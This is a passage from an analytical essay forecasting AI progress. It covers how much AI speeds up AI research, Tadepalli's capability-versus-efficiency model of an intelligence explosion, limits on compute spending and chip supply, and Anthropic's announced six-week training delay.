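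In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. DeepMind attributed its newest model's unusually high score to more computing power and organizational investment.

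Extensive automation can have little effect on a project's overall speed. If writing code takes 30% of a project's time and AI reduces that to nothing, the project runs only 1 / 0.7, or about 1.4, times as fast. The other 70% still goes to choosing experiments, waiting for results and deciding what they mean.

In an interview published on November 29, DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu nevertheless called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International. This can be consistent with the October report, because if each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI could be helping a great deal just to keep progress on its old trend. But Kavukcuoglu was promoting the company's models, while the October report at least relied on an internal index.

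AI may also be starting to help with choosing experiments. In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave models and 24 recruited experts eight open-ended AI research tasks. A fixed coding agent ran the experiments, so the comparison tested how well the models and experts chose and interpreted them. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt on each task, and this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. A company whose research became 2.3 times as efficient could do the same work with less than half the chips. However, eight tasks are a small sample, and good choices on small problems may not carry over to research programs that last months.

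*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, which Karthik Tadepalli of the research group GovAI published in October, argues that if the number of researchers and chips stayed fixed, a self-sustaining acceleration would require AI to improve in both capability and efficiency. Capability here means the range of research tasks AI can do, and efficiency means how much research it produces per unit of computing power on tasks it can already do.

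Neither can replace the other. If AI learns to do more tasks but runs no more efficiently, the company has to spread the same chips over more work. If AI becomes more efficient but learns no new tasks, the tasks left to people hold up the rest. With an unlimited supply of AI workers, total research can rise by no more than

1 / (1 − s)^2.56

times, where s is the share of tasks AI can do and the exponent reflects how poorly tasks substitute for one another. The limit is about 6 times when AI can do half the tasks and 370 times when it can do 90%.

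Tadepalli estimates capability from time horizons and assumes that each doubling automates about 60% of the research that only people could do before. On this assumption, capability is growing more than fast enough. Efficiency is more likely to be the bottleneck, because its return of 1.07 is barely above the required 1. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli warns against treating this figure as a probability, because it depends on ranges chosen to cover very uncertain evidence. Uncertainty about efficiency alone accounts for 45% of the variation in the result.

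The model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, and including it would make an acceleration harder. It also leaves out any added benefit from AI having better research judgment than any person, which would make an acceleration easier.

Economists face the same bottleneck problem when they model the whole economy. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes a model in which explosive growth begins once AI does 13% of tasks. This low threshold depends on the assumption that the tasks people still do cannot hold back the rest of the economy. If they can, growth may fade unless AI keeps taking over new tasks quickly enough.

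### How long spending can keep growing

If American spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data centers, which Klein put at 2.5% of GDP, doubled every year while the economy grew little, its share would rise as follows:

| Years from now | Share of GDP |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% |
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 4 | 40% |

At 20% of GDP, AI spending would about equal all of the country's current investment, including in houses and roads. At 40%, it would match military spending at the height of the Second World War. Spending growth will have to slow within a few years unless AI makes the economy much larger.

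Investors may be expecting that. Wachter calculates that productivity must rise by a factor of about 2.7 for current AI investments just to break even. An economy 2.7 times as large would bring the 40% down to 15%. But this estimate assumes that investors are right about their returns, so it isn't evidence that the spending is affordable.

The leading companies can increase their computing power faster than the industry for a while by taking a larger share of its chips. OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI thinks the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. World capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a company that starts with 12.5% of the total and grows fivefold a year would reach 50% in about two years, after which it could not grow much faster than the total.

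If budgets stopped growing, compute would grow about a quarter as fast on a logarithmic scale. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, the growth of time horizons would slow in proportion, so they would double about every 15 months instead of the current 3.6.

Their own forecast assumes a milder slowdown, based on OpenAI's projections of its spending up to 2030. AI would complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and reach 80% reliability about seven years later than the simple trend implies. These dates already look too late, because time horizons have doubled faster than every seven months, the rate the forecast started from. OpenAI has also committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. The forecast excludes the case in which AI researchers keep improving algorithms without more chips.

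The *International AI Safety Report 2026* expects the next generation of models to cost between $1 billion and $10 billion each to train. If those models don't earn enough, it says, companies may cut their spending sharply, and progress would then depend more on better algorithms. The cuts might also slow work on those algorithms, since most R&D computing goes to the experiments that produce them.

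Developers could run short of physical supplies before they run short of money. In 2024, Epoch AI examined electric power, chip manufacturing, training data and the unavoidable delays in moving data during training. It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 400 times the compute used to train Grok 4. If compute grows fivefold a year, developers would reach that scale in the spring of 2029.

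Shortages can slow growth well before then. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all the high-speed memory for AI chips, and a new factory takes years to build. If buyers double their budgets while suppliers deliver only 30% more, each dollar buys 35% less. Anthropic plans to set up its own data centers, as Forlini reports, but it will still need chips, memory and power from the same suppliers as everyone else.

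Companies can also choose to slow down. In its prospectus, Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators but, in Mowshowitz's reading, made most other ways of slowing progress conditional on the rest of the industry joining in. On November 30, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had nevertheless delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. If compute grows fivefold a year, it grows by about 20% in six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. Anthropic's smaller experiments and its competitors' work continue during the delay.
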